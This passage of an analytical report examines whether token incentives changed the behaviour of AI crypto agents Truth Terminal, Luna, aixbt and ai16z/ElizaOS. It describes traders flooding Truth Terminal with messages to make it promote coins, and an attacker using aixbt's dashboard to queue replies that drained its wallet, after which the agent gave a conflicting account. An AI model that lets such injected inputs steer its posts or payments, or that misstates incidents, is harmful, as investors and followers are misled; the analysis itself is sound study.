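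Mafrur worked mainly from project documents and earlier research and gives no traffic counts for the two marketplaces. Most of the 10 projects are infrastructure rather than single agents. The review is still useful here because it describes tokens that people need in order to buy something, so their prices should be tied more closely to use than those of most agent tokens. But Mafrur cites an analysis of 891 Ethereum tokens in which average use for the intended purpose had fallen 90% since 2017 while speculation grew. Almost all the AI work in these projects happens off the blockchain, so a customer generally has to trust that the seller ran the promised model, just as an investor has to trust that an agent made its own trades.

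*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to September 1, 2026, followed 275 tokens from April 2025. By the update, 195 still traded. The group had lost 36.4% of its combined value, and the 80 tokens that stopped trading accounted for only a small part of that loss. In a smaller set of well-known projects, the median survivor kept 21.8% of its April 2025 value. Agents that trade or manage portfolios did worst, with a median of 9%, though that figure comes from only a few projects. All these losses came on top of the crash, which happened well before April 2025.

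Shen and colleagues also checked whether teams were still working. For 364 projects with both a token and public code, they counted a token as alive if its market capitalization was above $1 million, and the code as alive if someone had updated it in the previous 180 days.

| | Code updated | Code not updated |
|---|---|---|
| Token above $1 million | 120 | 50 |
| Token at or below $1 million | 107 | 87 |

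Among projects with a live token, 71% had recent code, compared with 55% of those whose token had effectively died. The second figure should be much lower if teams worked only to support a token's price. Many teams with dead tokens evidently had another reason to continue, such as paying customers, investors or an interest in the software. Fifty projects had a live token but old code, which means their tokens kept a price for at least six months without visible work.

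The gap between 71% and 55% could mean that a falling token price makes teams give up, or that traders sell when a team stops working. Teams that publish their code are also probably more committed than those that don't. An update counts the same whether it improves the agent or adds a page for staking its token, so the figures can't show what teams were trying to achieve when they kept working.

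## Truth Terminal, Luna and aixbt: what the agents said and did

Unlike wallet records, an agent's posts and its operator's interviews can show what the agent talked about and who chose its words. Truth Terminal had posted on X for almost four months before anyone created the GOAT token. Luna had performed on TikTok for about six months before it had a token, while aixbt had one from the start. This section examines whether each agent's record shows mission drift.

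### Truth Terminal before GOAT

In March 2024 Ayrey launched the Infinite Backrooms, a website on which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, talked to each other continuously. Some of these conversations built a joke religion around goatse, an obscene image that internet pranksters had shared for years. Ayrey and Claude wrote a mock research paper about the religion, which Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates to April 20. Ayrey then further trained Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone modify, on text he had chosen. According to *Truth Terminal a reconstruction of events*, a timeline with links to the original posts, this text included the paper and about 500 of the strangest conversations. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) describes the text as transcripts of Ayrey's conversations with Claude, which he had used as a diary.

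Truth Terminal began posting on X on June 17. For over two weeks it posted general thoughts and jokes. On July 5 it announced that 4chan, a forum known for crude humor, would be its main source of information. On July 8 it first mentioned goatse, three hours after a user had asked it a question containing the words "deep shitposts". From then on it described its purpose as promoting the "Goatse Singularity". Ayrey had trained it on a paper about goatse, so the subject would probably have come up eventually without any special trigger. The timeline instead compares the bot to a sleeper agent, a model with a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off.

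The bot's main subject therefore changed within about three weeks of its first post, when it had no token, so another change of subject in October would not by itself show that a token was the cause.

Also in July, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, discussed giving the bot money. It replied with a list of plans and its "core goals", which were to make fart jokes, write poetry and think about the Goatse Singularity. This was the closest it came to stating a mission. The model wrote these goals, though Ayrey had chosen its training text and reviewed its posts. Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin, which he later called a research grant with no conditions.

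The plans included a token, which the bot proposed selling only to people who had interacted with its account enough, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* reports that users soon began "farming" interactions with the bot, although this gradually died down. The hope of a token had affected what people sent the bot three months before GOAT existed. Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) points out that Ayrey himself signaled in August that he intended to do something like the bot's plan. GOAT came from an outsider, but endorsing a coin was consistent with these earlier plans.

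### How the bot came to endorse GOAT

At 10:11 p.m. on October 10, Truth Terminal posted about an invented species called Goatseus Maximus. At 11:17 p.m. a crypto user sent it a link to a new coin with that name. Ayrey asked the bot at 1:16 a.m. whether it endorsed the coin, and 12 minutes later it posted that it did.

Ayrey told Walker that he had asked the bot the question several times and compared the answers. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, which Ayrey calls branches. He said the bot endorsed the coin in all of them, so he approved the post. The Information reports that the bot hyped the coin without prompting from Ayrey. Ayrey's account and the times of the posts contradict this, at least for the formal endorsement.

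The agreement between branches shows that the endorsement wasn't due to chance, but not where the enthusiasm came from, because every branch started from the same input. By then that input could include messages from people who owned GOAT, and Squiffs reports that buyers quickly coaxed the bot into discussing the coin. The model's training is an equally good explanation. Ayrey had built a bot that posted about spreading a goatse religion, and someone offered it a goatse coin that would help it do that.

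What happened next is better evidence of pressure from traders. After users complained about the bot's posts, Ayrey wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how it handled mentions, the posts that other users address to it. He was blaming the mentions, which he was best placed to inspect. He also treated the promotion as a fault to fix, although he owned GOAT.

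Blockworks estimates that hundreds of people had spent months promoting their own tokens to Truth Terminal. Once the bot had a public wallet, they could also send it coins, and within two weeks of GOAT's launch it had received more than 300 kinds. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who looked up its contents would see the coins' names. Some fans searched the Claude conversations for ideas the bot might favor and found an outline for a coin called SCOOP. They created the coin and sent the bot the share specified in the outline, which was briefly worth over $7 million.

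On October 23 the bot replied to Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, by asking about Russell, which is the name of both Armstrong's dog and a memecoin. CoinDesk (2024) reports that someone had spammed the bot with the word beforehand. One wallet bought RUSSELL 92 seconds before the reply and sold it 92 seconds after. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) traced another wallet that spent $7,500 two minutes before the reply and made a $20,000 profit over the next two hours.

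A spammer could have expected a mention of Russell at some point, but if Ayrey released each reply, a stranger could not have known exactly when. The buyers may have been lucky, or they may have bought whenever a reply seemed likely. Someone may also have known about the reply in advance, and the trades alone can't rule that out. Hoang (2024) reports in *Base Meme Coin Surges 600% After “Terminal of Truths” Mention* that the episode led to new measures to detect spam.

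The people pushing RUSSELL and SCOOP did not need to own GOAT. An agent whose posts can move prices will attract this kind of pressure even without its own token, so removing GOAT would not have ended the pressure.

### Ayrey's control and his stake

Andy Ayrey has repeatedly said that Truth Terminal is not fully autonomous, though some accounts call it that, and IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* describes it as posting without human involvement. Walker reports that the bot can't post without Ayrey's input, and that if it is about to publish something terrible, he generates more options until a better one appears. Lazar adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and selected which posts the bot would reply to. In DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, Ayrey said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture. The number of deletions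 is a poor measure of his influence, because he made most of his choices before anything appeared on X.

He had this control before there was any money in GOAT. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*, which covers the July grant, describes the posts as selectively released after his review. This makes the before-and-after comparison fairer because the coin did not change who reviewed the posts, although it did give him a financial interest.

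Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, and the bot's wallet had about 1.93 million. Together that was about 0.3% of the supply, and Blockworks says all of it came from gifts. Ayrey told DL News that he kept his own holding low to avoid "getting memetically captured myself". Still, at the late-October price of about $0.70, his holding was worth $875,000, a lot of money for an independent researcher, and a 10% rise would have made him $87,500 on paper.

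Around October 20, a typo showed how traders might sell a token if they suspect that a human controls the agent. Hoang (2024), in *GOAT Meme Coin Plummets 50% Amid Doubts Over AI-Driven ‘Terminal of Truths’*, reports that a spelling mistake in one post led people to suspect that a human had written it. GOAT fell from $0.40 to $0.20 within a day, then recovered to $0.33 after Ayrey explained that language models make typos too. On paper, his holding fell from $500,000 to $250,000 and then rose to about $412,000.

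The fall suggests that buyers were paying partly for the belief that an AI was speaking. This gives an operator a reason to hide their edits, or to let through posts they would otherwise reject. Nothing in the record shows that Ayrey did either, and he openly described his role in choosing posts. But the incentive works against the filtering he needed to keep traders' coins out of the bot's posts.

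Ayrey explained the typo by saying that the bot's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it has seen in that session. If a model can pick up its audience's spelling this way, it can presumably pick up their talk of coins too.

Ayrey was less certain about where the agency lay. In Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he considers whether the agent is the model, which had persuaded him to act on its behalf; the ideas inside it, which had led strangers to create coins; or the bot as a whole, including his own choice of branches. Lazar calls Ayrey "the agent's agent" because he carried out the bot's wishes after consulting it. These descriptions need some caution because the project's value depended on the bot seeming independent. Ayrey comes closest to saying that the market changed his own behavior when he tells Walker that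 the bot was like a badly behaved dog that was in a sense walking him, "especially once people started giving it money".

### What became of Truth Terminal

GOAT passed $1 billion in market capitalization about a month after its launch, but by October 2025 it was worth about $80 million. Walker puts the peak value of the bot's holdings at about $50 million in one place and over $66 million in another. Yu and colleagues recorded a loss for the bot's treasury, but people had filled the wallet with gifts, so much of that loss may be money that nobody at the project spent.

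The attention also made Ayrey a target. On October 29, 2024, hackers took over his personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. It took him three days to recover the account. Some people suspected Ayrey of running a scam, but an independent blockchain investigator's report supported his version of events. The hack didn't affect the bot's own X account or the wallets.

Ayrey hired a team, and in early 2025 he set up the Truth Collective, a planned nonprofit that will own the bot's wallets and intellectual property until the law allows an AI to own things. He also runs a research lab, Upward Spiral, funded by two venture capital firms and an individual investor. He is building Loria, an open-source platform where people and AI agents can interact. By October 2025 the bot had nearly 250,000 followers. Its website listed goals that included investing in stocks and real estate,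 planting trees and "buying" Marc Andreessen.

Walker describes the bot's usual subjects as forests, goatse, its relationship with Ayrey, the future of AI and memes. This list is close to the mission of July 2024 and does not include coins. The record fits a burst of promotion in October 2024 better than lasting drift, though a weekly count of posts about coins would be firmer evidence. Traders' messages very likely caused part of that burst. The public record shows that the people involved spent the following year on research and on the bot's legal status, rather than on supporting the price of GOAT.

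### Luna: a target for followers

Virtuals itself operated Luna. It had a further reason to want Luna's token to do well, because Luna was the first agent it launched with a token, and a rising price advertised the platform to other founders.

Luna debuted as a K-pop singer in April 2024, and its token followed in October. In *I interviewed Luna* (2025), a transcript from the podcast When Shift Happens, the interviewer says that Luna fully controlled its own X account and that its first goal was to reach 100,000 followers. At the time, it had almost 50,000 followers on X and more than 950,000 on TikTok.

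A goal of gaining followers can still lead an agent to post a lot about a token. When asked how it had grown, Luna credited inside jokes with fans, memes, polls and poetry, and then live commentary on its trades of LUNA, its own token. Luna ran on GAME, and if many of the account's readers on X were crypto traders, GAME's planner could sensibly choose posts about trades to gain followers, without anyone instructing the agent to raise the token's price.

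The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what attracted people, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for its success without any data on why users followed it. The agent also said that some of its behavior was scripted, and it rated its own autonomy at eight out of ten, a figure with no clear meaning.

Luna's makers built commentary on LUNA trades into the livestream and let fans spend LUNA on tips that triggered dances or changes of outfit. They planned songs and dance challenges for TikTok and YouTube, and token updates and crypto news for X. The token talk on X was therefore planned, and the singing continued elsewhere. Comparing Luna's TikTok videos from before October with its X posts from after it would exaggerate any change, because the two were meant for different audiences.

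Luna also paid for attention. Solana Compass reports that from October 26, 2024, the agent sent tokens to users who engaged with its content. It ran a drawing contest with money from its wallet and paid another agent, STIX, $1 per image. In the interview, it described paying an artist $500 for a mural. These payments may have been good publicity, but they make follower and reply counts a poorer measure of whether anyone found the agent entertaining, because people hoping for a tip have a reason to reply even to dull posts.

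Solana Compass also says that Luna earned about $1.2 million a month in tips from fans within months of its launch. That would be more than five times the average monthly revenue of all the agents selling services through Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol. The profile reads like promotion, so the figure needs independent support. Even if it is right, speculation that raised LUNA's price would also have raised the dollar value of tips paid in the token, so the figure doesn't separate fans' enthusiasm from the market.

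When the interviewer asked what would happen if the token did badly, the agent answered that the token's price was not the only measure of success and that it aimed to build a community. The token had recently been worth more than $100 million. At least a year after the launch, Zerion's *Luna by Virtuals (LUNA)* listed the token's total value as $6.2 million and still described Luna as an emotional singer with a gentle spirit.

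HOL's *Agent Profile Luna*, a later listing of the agent's services, describes Luna as a brand ambassador and campaign organizer for crypto token projects, with a squad of other agents that produces memes, token avatars and commercial music videos. Luna's original audience was fans of a singer, but its customers are now people who issue tokens. This is the best evidence of a changed mission among the three agents.

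Luna's shift to selling promotional campaigns only partly fits the definition of mission drift used here, because the campaigns promote other people's tokens. Selling them may support LUNA's price a little, but it also brings in ordinary service income, which could make an agent less dependent on its token. The market around Luna is a more likely cause of the shift than the fall in LUNA's price. Luna's operator ran a launchpad with thousands of founders who needed publicity, and Luna could sell it to them because it had a large following. Showing that the price fall drove the shift would require the makers' reasons for it, or at least the date when they started selling campaigns.

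### aixbt: a market commentator with its own token

aixbt posts commentary on cryptocurrencies, so talking about tokens was its job from the beginning. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical characteristics, and potential value accumulation path*, reports that it gained over 300,000 followers in less than three months. It posted about a token, project or topic every hour and answered more than 2,000 mentions a day.

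Khemani was 99% sure that software wrote the replies. No team could type so many in the same style, the account published logs of how it produced them, and an answer about football was a year out of date, as one would expect from a model without recent information. The hourly posts had no such logs, so people could have written and scheduled them. Even if the model wrote them, the developers decided which information it saw. Khemani warned that a project could pay the developers to feed the model favorable material about it, though he gave no evidence that anyone had.

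Khemani also praised aixbt for avoiding small, risky tokens, but his own example of MIRA suggests that this caution had limits. MIRA reached a market capitalization of $70 million within hours of its creation, and aixbt posted about it while misunderstanding what the project did. The mistake could have come from an automated system following the crowd, which would fit Khemani's view that the developers mainly chose sources and subjects.

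BeInCrypto, using data from the tracker Sentient Market, reported that 48% of the tokens aixbt promoted rose afterward and that the average return was 19%. If the average covers every recommendation, a few large gains must have raised it. PIPPIN, for example, rose more than 600% after a post on January 9, 2025. One such gain among 100 recommendations adds six percentage points to the average.

These figures need to be compared with those for similar tokens that aixbt didn't mention, since many AI tokens were rising sharply around that time. Khemani cites a separate week-long analysis which found that the posts did move prices, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million, but that most tokens returned to normal trading within hours. These brief effects suggest that the posts attracted attention more than they revealed lasting value. Anyone who knew the next post in advance could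 also have profited from them.

Neither set of figures shows whether aixbt favored Virtuals' tokens. A researcher could test this by comparing how often aixbt mentioned them with how often it mentioned tokens of similar size and trading volume on other platforms. A high count of mentions alone would not show favoritism, because Virtuals' tokens were a large part of the market aixbt covered.

aixbt's own token had one use in January 2025. Anyone who held 600,000 of them, which cost more than $200,000, could use the aixbt Terminal, a tool for market analysis. At the price on March 18, the same number cost about $56,000, and at the market capitalization of September 2026 they would have cost about $13,000, if the requirement had stayed the same. The fee for the tool therefore depended on speculation, and every user of it had a stake in the token's price. That gave the team a reason to improve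 the Terminal, because a better tool could attract buyers, but also a reason to keep its readers optimistic about the token.

Khemani's advice, which would be strange to give a commentator without a token, shows how a token can affect a team's plans. He thought the token needed a way to capture value and suggested either a launchpad or a framework that would let other people build agents like aixbt. He admitted that a framework would remove aixbt's main advantage, since anyone could then launch a competitor.

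### Who controlled aixbt's dashboard

On March 18, 2025, aixbt's wallet sent about 55 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to an attacker. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) identifies the person who oversees the account only as 0rxbt. 0rxbt said the attacker had gained access to a dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys.

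The agent gave a different account. According to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, it first posted that someone had "baited" it into sending the money, and also put the loss at 30 ether. 0rxbt denied that anyone had tricked the agent. The agent's later posts dropped the claim and promised better security after a server migration. The model may have guessed at what happened and then picked up 0rxbt's explanation from its input, or somebody may have changed its instructions. 0rxbt also had a reason to prefer the dashboard explanation, because an agent that strangers could talk out of its money would be a worse product.

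The breach weakens Khemani's argument about the replies. Their number still suggests that software wrote nearly all of them, but 0rxbt's account of the breach implies that a person with dashboard access could insert one, so nobody can be sure that the model wrote any particular reply. A pseudonymous operator decided what had gone wrong and how to fix it, and token holders had no part in this.

That day the agent posted to its investors, "if you're trading aixbt this doesn't change fundamentals". The token still fell by more than 21%, to about $0.094. With roughly a billion tokens, that took about $25 million off their paper value, around 250 times the amount stolen. As with Truth Terminal's typo, traders reacted strongly to doubts about who or what controlled the agent. This is a kind of market discipline, since it gives an operator a reason to protect the dashboard, but it also rewards the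 operator for sounding reassuring before anyone has established the facts.

A market commentator that reassures buyers of its own token has a conflict of interest, and aixbt has had that conflict since it launched. There is no earlier period without a token to compare against, and posting about tokens was always its stated purpose. Its record is evidence that its design mixed analysis with promotion, and a change in its goals would be detectable only if it made that mixing worse. The hourly posts would be the place to look for such a change, particularly if the team published what the model had read before writing each one.

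## How ai16z became ElizaOS, from the project's own records

ai16z published its mission in its first week, and its contributors archived daily summaries of the project's Discord chats. That makes it possible to compare the dates of holders' demands with what the team did next. The summaries need care because a language model wrote most of them. In one from January 2025, ElizaOS (2025) reports a contributor's view that the summaries needed more work to reduce hallucinations, or invented details. Documents that people published themselves, such as a signed proposal for the token, are better evidence of what they wanted and why.

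### A fund that would take advice from its holders

ai16z launched on October 24, 2024 through daos.fun, a Solana service for setting up investment DAOs, and raised $75,000. The launch announcement, which *ai16z Recap* reproduces in a digest of the first week, was signed "Marc AIndreessen", the name of the AI that was to run the fund. The developers modeled it on Marc Andreessen, the investor who had funded Truth Terminal.

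That week Shaw Walters, then known only as Shaw, said the "stated goal" was to beat the real Andreessen at investing, but the "real goal" was to give people autonomous systems that their communities could trust. So when the project later put software ahead of the fund, it moved closer to what its founder had said he wanted from the start.

Holders with enough tokens were to be able to pitch investments to AI Marc in a chat. An adviser would name a token and say how confident they were. The agent would then work out how much money it would have made by following the advice, and trust the adviser more after a gain and less after a loss. The size of an adviser's holding would also count. The announcement said this would stop malicious people from manipulating the system, but it did not explain how the agent should treat a large holder with a bad record.

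An adviser could have gamed the track record by recommending a thinly traded memecoin and then buying it to push up the price. Once the fund traded with real money, its own purchases would also have raised the prices of the coins its advisers recommended.

Weighting advice by holdings would have given a few people a lot of influence. An early supporter called Elijah spent 80 SOL and ended up with about 17% of the supply. He pledged 11% of the supply to a fund for developers and kept about 5%, or roughly 55 million tokens. By January 2025 a holder needed 100,000 tokens to count as a "partner" and enter a private channel. That many tokens cost about $27,000 in mid-November 2024 and about $236,000 at the token's peak.

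### How much of the fund existed

The team planned to move from testing to simulated trades and then to real ones, and eventually to run the agent in a trusted execution environment. Eliza Labs had announced a research lab at Stanford University by December 2024, and Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project* still described the DAO's assets at the time of the announcement as "set to be traded" by the AI. On January 11, 2025, a chat participant asked for a system that would let AI Marc invest in partner projects.

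Parts of the plan did exist. The framework's published code included a trust score that could block a swap. DegenAI, a more aggressive trading agent from the same developer, was trading by January 2025, according to a team member who gave few details. ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for December 29 lists a DegenAI "autotrader" open to anyone with at least a million tokens. But Yu and colleagues could not confirm that software had made ai16z's trades. The team's own doubts about language models as traders would also be a good reason to abandon an AI-run fund, even one without a token.

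Voting was also slow to arrive. The launch contract allowed the DAO to create more tokens, and in the first week holders were waiting for a web page where they could vote to remove that power. Nine months later, ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for July 28 still listed a voting system as work in progress.

From the first week, the fund's managers planned to spend their share of its profits on DegenAI's token. *ai16z Recap* gives this share as 8% of profits in one place and as a 1% management fee in another. Because the managers had planned from the start to use income to support a related token, later buybacks aren't in themselves evidence of mission drift.

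### Two tokens called Eliza

The first big quarrel with token holders was over Eliza, the framework's mascot. On November 9, 2024, Walters posted that ai16z would not issue a coin for her but that he would let other developers do so. A week later an anonymous team issued one through vvaifu.fun, a launchpad that used the framework. The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* (2024) reports that Walters neither endorsed this coin nor distanced himself from it, although he reposted the news that 70 million of the tokens had gone to ai16z's treasury.

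On November 19 he backed a different Eliza token, from a partner he did not name. The older coin fell about 65% within hours, according to The Block. CoinDesk's *Dueling 'Eliza' AI Tokens Boom and Zoom in Frenzied Trading* (2024) reports a steeper fall, from a market capitalization of $40 million to $6 million in half an hour, while the new coin briefly reached $100 million.

Walters said that he and the partner had been planning the launch when somebody else launched a token first, using ai16z's artwork. He also called the new token "essential" for giving Eliza her own stories, separate from ai16z's branding. The new token's creators had pledged part of the supply to ai16z's treasury, but the treasury already held tokens from the older coin, so the donation alone doesn't explain his choice.

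Holders of the older coin were promised 10% of the new one. Walters said he had arranged this with the older coin's creators before the launch, so it wasn't a concession to the protests. He kept his endorsement despite them. "Should I have just stopped, canceled, killed the partnership?" he asked.

The blockchain analysis account Lookonchain alleged that insiders had bought the older coin and sold it before he announced the new one. It linked one of the wallets to an ai16z partner called Logan. Walters replied that Logan had bought the wrong coin, thinking it was the launch partner's, and sold it after learning that the partner's coin did not exist yet. Even if that is true, Logan seems to have known about a planned launch that was not public.

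Neither outlet's account suggests that anyone changed the Eliza software or the character's instructions that day. The market values of the two tokens moved by tens of millions of dollars because of what Walters endorsed.

### What the partners asked for in December 2024

In discussions between December 19 and 23, the partners said the token's main problem was that its price didn't reflect the framework's popularity or the Stanford lab, according to *ai16z Tokenomics Discussions*, a scratchpad of chat summaries and draft answers. Projects built with Eliza could donate some of their tokens to the DAO, and were usually asked for 10%. But the DAO was reluctant to sell donated tokens, because selling would suggest that it had lost faith in the projects.

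The partners wanted an official launchpad that charged fees, and many wanted buybacks, staking rewards and a rule that agents pay each other in ai16z. They also hoped the project would build its own blockchain. Their model was Virtuals, which by their count had launched about 12,000 agents and generated more than $40 million in fees. One summary lists "even low quality agents get bid up" among the things working well there. Another records the belief that a good story and good tokenomics could raise the price a lot even with little actual revenue.

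On the second day, some participants objected that a launchpad would stretch the team, might make the token look like a security to regulators, and would probably collapse in a falling market. They preferred to concentrate on the framework. By the fourth day, though, most recorded opinion favored a single official launchpad.

Ejaaz, Mark and three colleagues then argued in *Tokenomics Proposal* that the token could not capture the value Eliza was creating. They wanted the core team to run the launchpad so that its operations would be "fully aligned with token holder interest". Half of all trading fees would be used to buy ai16z. *Discord Chats Compared to Proposal* explains that the other half would go into a liquidity pool along with the purchased ai16z, so the purchases would also make the new projects' tokens easier to trade.

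The proposal describes how several of its measures would work "narrative-wise". Staking, for example, would make holders look like long-term investors. The proposal's reasons for an independent blockchain include greater control over tokenomics and "the L1 premium narrative", the belief that investors pay more for the token of a standalone blockchain. Its writers were open about designing partly for the product and partly for how the token would look to buyers.

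By then the project had reworded its mission. The proposal gives the end goal as "decentralized, open-source AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and lists the fund as one of the project's four parts. ai16z's *Tokenomics Group*, a page for the holders working on the token, uses the same wording. The new wording was in place about two months after the launch and shortly before the token's peak, so a long fall in the token's price can't explain it. The software's popularity is a better explanation. More than 5,000 people had starred its code on GitHub, and developers had made 2,000 copies to work on.

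The partners are less clearly responsible for the launchpad. The scratchpad's draft answers describe it as "an acquisition play" with market-ready technology, and according to a summary of the fourth day, the team expected to launch in early January. A team is unlikely to find, acquire and prepare a launchpad within four days, so work on it had probably begun before the partners agreed they wanted one. The partners may still have influenced its terms.

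### January 2025: the quarrel and the new name

The launchpad did not appear in early January, and the sector's prices crashed. On January 11 the project's Discord server received 8,385 messages. In the partners' channel, 149 people posted 3,571 of them, about twice the 1,794 messages that 201 people posted in the coders' channel. The archive's summary of the partners' discussion is a single sentence on the need for tokenomics that align incentives. These counts show what the team would have seen if it opened Discord that day, but they don't measure how it spent its time, because developers do much of their work on GitHub and a day in the middle of a crash isn't typical.

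Part of the anger concerned Aiccelerate DAO, whose token, AICC, had just gone on sale. Its advisers included Walters and Skely, a core developer at ai16z. Wenser (2025) reports in *AICC drops over 75% in 3 days* that insiders had bought AICC before its launch for less than a thousandth of the price it then reached. Aiccelerate's co-founder, Ejaaz Ahamadeen, appears to be the Ejaaz who had presented ai16z's token proposal a few weeks earlier. ai16z's holders could reasonably ask whether people who were supposed to increase the value of their token were spending their time on another one.

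Walters said that his 5 SOL had turned into $2 million. He gave half of his AICC to the ai16z DAO and another 20% to contributors, which addressed some of the conflict of interest but not the time he had spent. Separately, holders of DegenAI's token had discovered that Skely had sold all of his tokens about 18 days earlier, and some wanted the project to fire him.

A few days later Walters posted that AICC had felt like a "vampire attack", in which one project drains users and money from another, and that he was withdrawing from memecoins because the culture was toxic. He said he would deal only with AI people and real builders from then on. He deleted the post, and three months later his company opened a token launchpad. He said something very similar in August 2026, so his statements about leaving tokens are weak evidence of what he will do.

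The same day's archive contains rare evidence of what the project's AI characters were allowed to say. A small team was making an animated news show in which Eliza, Marc and an AI version of Walters discussed work on the framework. One of the show's developers explained that audiences took anything the characters said as an endorsement, so the characters could not mention specific tokens that traders might exploit. The market had changed the characters' instructions, or at least the rules for their scripts, but the change was meant to keep them from promoting tokens.

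Some holders also wanted the agent DegenAI to make memes, as other AI projects did, and to talk more like aixbt. The archive lists these as requests, with no sign that the developers acted on them.

On January 26 Walters announced that ai16z would become ElizaOS. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) reports that Andreessen Horowitz had asked for a new name because people were confusing the project with the firm. Castro's *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement* (2026) describes the rebrand as a move from an investment vehicle to a platform for building agents. The firm's request explains why the project gave up a name based on the firm's, but the December documents had already put the framework first, so the request doesn't explain the shift to a platform.

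### auto.fun

The launchpad that the partners had wanted by January opened as auto.fun on April 17, 2025, according to Solana Compass' *Auto.fun*. Each token sold along a bonding curve and, once the curve held 113 SOL, moved to the Raydium exchange for a flat fee of 6 SOL. ElizaOS's *Auto.fun Launch and Updates* (2025) reports that after a token moved, its creator kept 90% of the fees from its pool and the platform used the other 10% to buy ai16z and add liquidity.

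The buybacks were therefore much smaller than the December proposal had suggested. For example, a 1% fee on $10 million of trading in graduated tokens would raise $100,000. Under the proposal, half of that, or $50,000, would have gone to buybacks, while under auto.fun's 10% share, only $10,000 would have. auto.fun also left out fees from before graduation, which the proposal would have included.

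The team gave two reasons for the launchpad in its announcement, ElizaOS's *auto.fun*. The first was that ai16z had launched with no tokens reserved to pay for development, and selling tokens would have frightened holders. auto.fun would help other teams avoid this problem by letting them buy up to half of their supply before the market opened and earn trading fees afterward. The second reason concerned ai16z's holders. Under the heading "auto.fun is YOURS", the team promised them that every graduated token would contribute to the buybacks and that pools pairing those tokens with ai16z would follow.

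The project did need money. In *Proposal for the ai16z token design*, Sumanov also called the ecosystem economically unsustainable and said it had no way to earn money from open-source software, though Sumanov's company was offering a new token design and had a reason to criticize the old one. The graduation fee fits the revenue explanation. But a company short of cash would not normally spend income on its own token, so the buybacks fit better with an effort to satisfy holders, or to raise the value of tokens that the team and treasury owned.

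auto.fun is the clearest case of the company building something that holders had asked for in order to support the token. The announcement also says that a second version of the framework was on its way, so the team had not stopped working on the software, and no public record shows how it divided its time between the two.

### A new token and a larger supply

In September 2025, Eliza Labs opened a website for swapping ai16z for a new token, elizaOS. By then ai16z's price had fallen about 96% from its peak. In October, ElizaOS (2025) described the exchange as ten new tokens for each old one, with six going to the holder and four to the treasury. Holders would therefore have more tokens, but only 60% of those issued in the exchange.

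A holder of 1% of the old supply (11 million tokens) would receive 66 million. ElizaOS's *Tokenomics* (2025) gives the new total as 11 billion, so the holder's share would fall to 0.6%. The page describes the growth from 6.6 billion to 11 billion as 40%, but it is 67%. The additional tokens make up 40% of the new total, which may be where the figure comes from. Most of the additional tokens were not available for sale at first. The supply in circulation rose by 882 million, or about 13%.

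In December 2024 the partners had asked the team not to increase the supply, so this went against one of their clearest demands. The team gave several reasons for the migration, and they explain different parts of it:

- **The name.** The old token still had the name that Andreessen Horowitz had objected to. A new name doesn't require more tokens.
- **Exchange listings.** In a December 2025 chat that ElizaOS (2025) summarizes, Odilitime, who often answered for the team, said that many exchanges would not support the technical standard behind the old token. In January a contributor called DorianD added that nobody could audit the old contract and that exchanges such as Coinbase would not accept it. That justifies a new contract, but again not a larger supply.
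- **Use on several blockchains.** The new token worked on Ethereum, Base and BSC as well as Solana. It needed liquidity on each of them, and the project set aside the 882 million tokens for this purpose and for exchange listings.
- **Money.** The rest of the increase went mainly to the foundation, the community, the team and investors. It gave the project the reserve that auto.fun's announcement had complained of lacking.

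Only the need for liquidity and money explains the larger supply. Walters gave a vaguer explanation in public, saying that the software had moved from an experimental sandbox to production-ready infrastructure and that "the underlying token also needed to evolve".

The process also upset people. In October the team had told holders there would be no snapshot, so they could buy ai16z before the migration and swap it later. The migration began on November 6. On November 11 the team introduced a snapshot, and only tokens that a wallet held at that moment could be swapped. Anyone who relied on the October announcement and bought after the snapshot could not swap those tokens.

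If the change was meant to please exchanges, it had little lasting success. By late December, holders feared that three Korean exchanges would drop the token. ElizaOS (2026) reports that Bitget had delisted it by April because too few people were trading it.

The project also moved toward the blockchain the partners had wanted. In the week before the planned migration, ElizaOS (2025) announced that Walters had unveiled Jeju, a chain for games and AI. Jeju would run on Base, so it was more modest than the independent blockchain proposed in December. Users would pay its fees in elizaOS tokens.

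### "Build, don't talk about the token"

By January 2026 the partners' complaint had changed. In an argument on January 20, they said that the token had fallen by 70% and that the team's policy of "build, don't talk about the token" looked like a lack of interest in it (ElizaOS, 2026). If the falling price had turned the team into promoters, one would expect the opposite. Market discipline doesn't fit well either, because the partners thought the team was ignoring the price rather than improving the product in response.

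Odilitime answered with a plan to move from the framework to a paid cloud service and then to Jeju, whose development would continue through 2027. When asked why anyone should buy or keep the token, he admitted that its value wasn't clear unless investors watched Walters's video streams. In December, he had told holders that cloud revenue "drives" buybacks. In January, other participants still described those buybacks as something Walters had discussed but the team had not confirmed.

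The remedies people suggested would have taken up the developers' time. They included a research blog, articles based on Walters's interviews, and a campaign to present the core developers as thought leaders. One contributor wanted regular technical updates that non-programmers could understand. Promotion can be hard to separate from ordinary communication, since much of this would also have helped the software's users.

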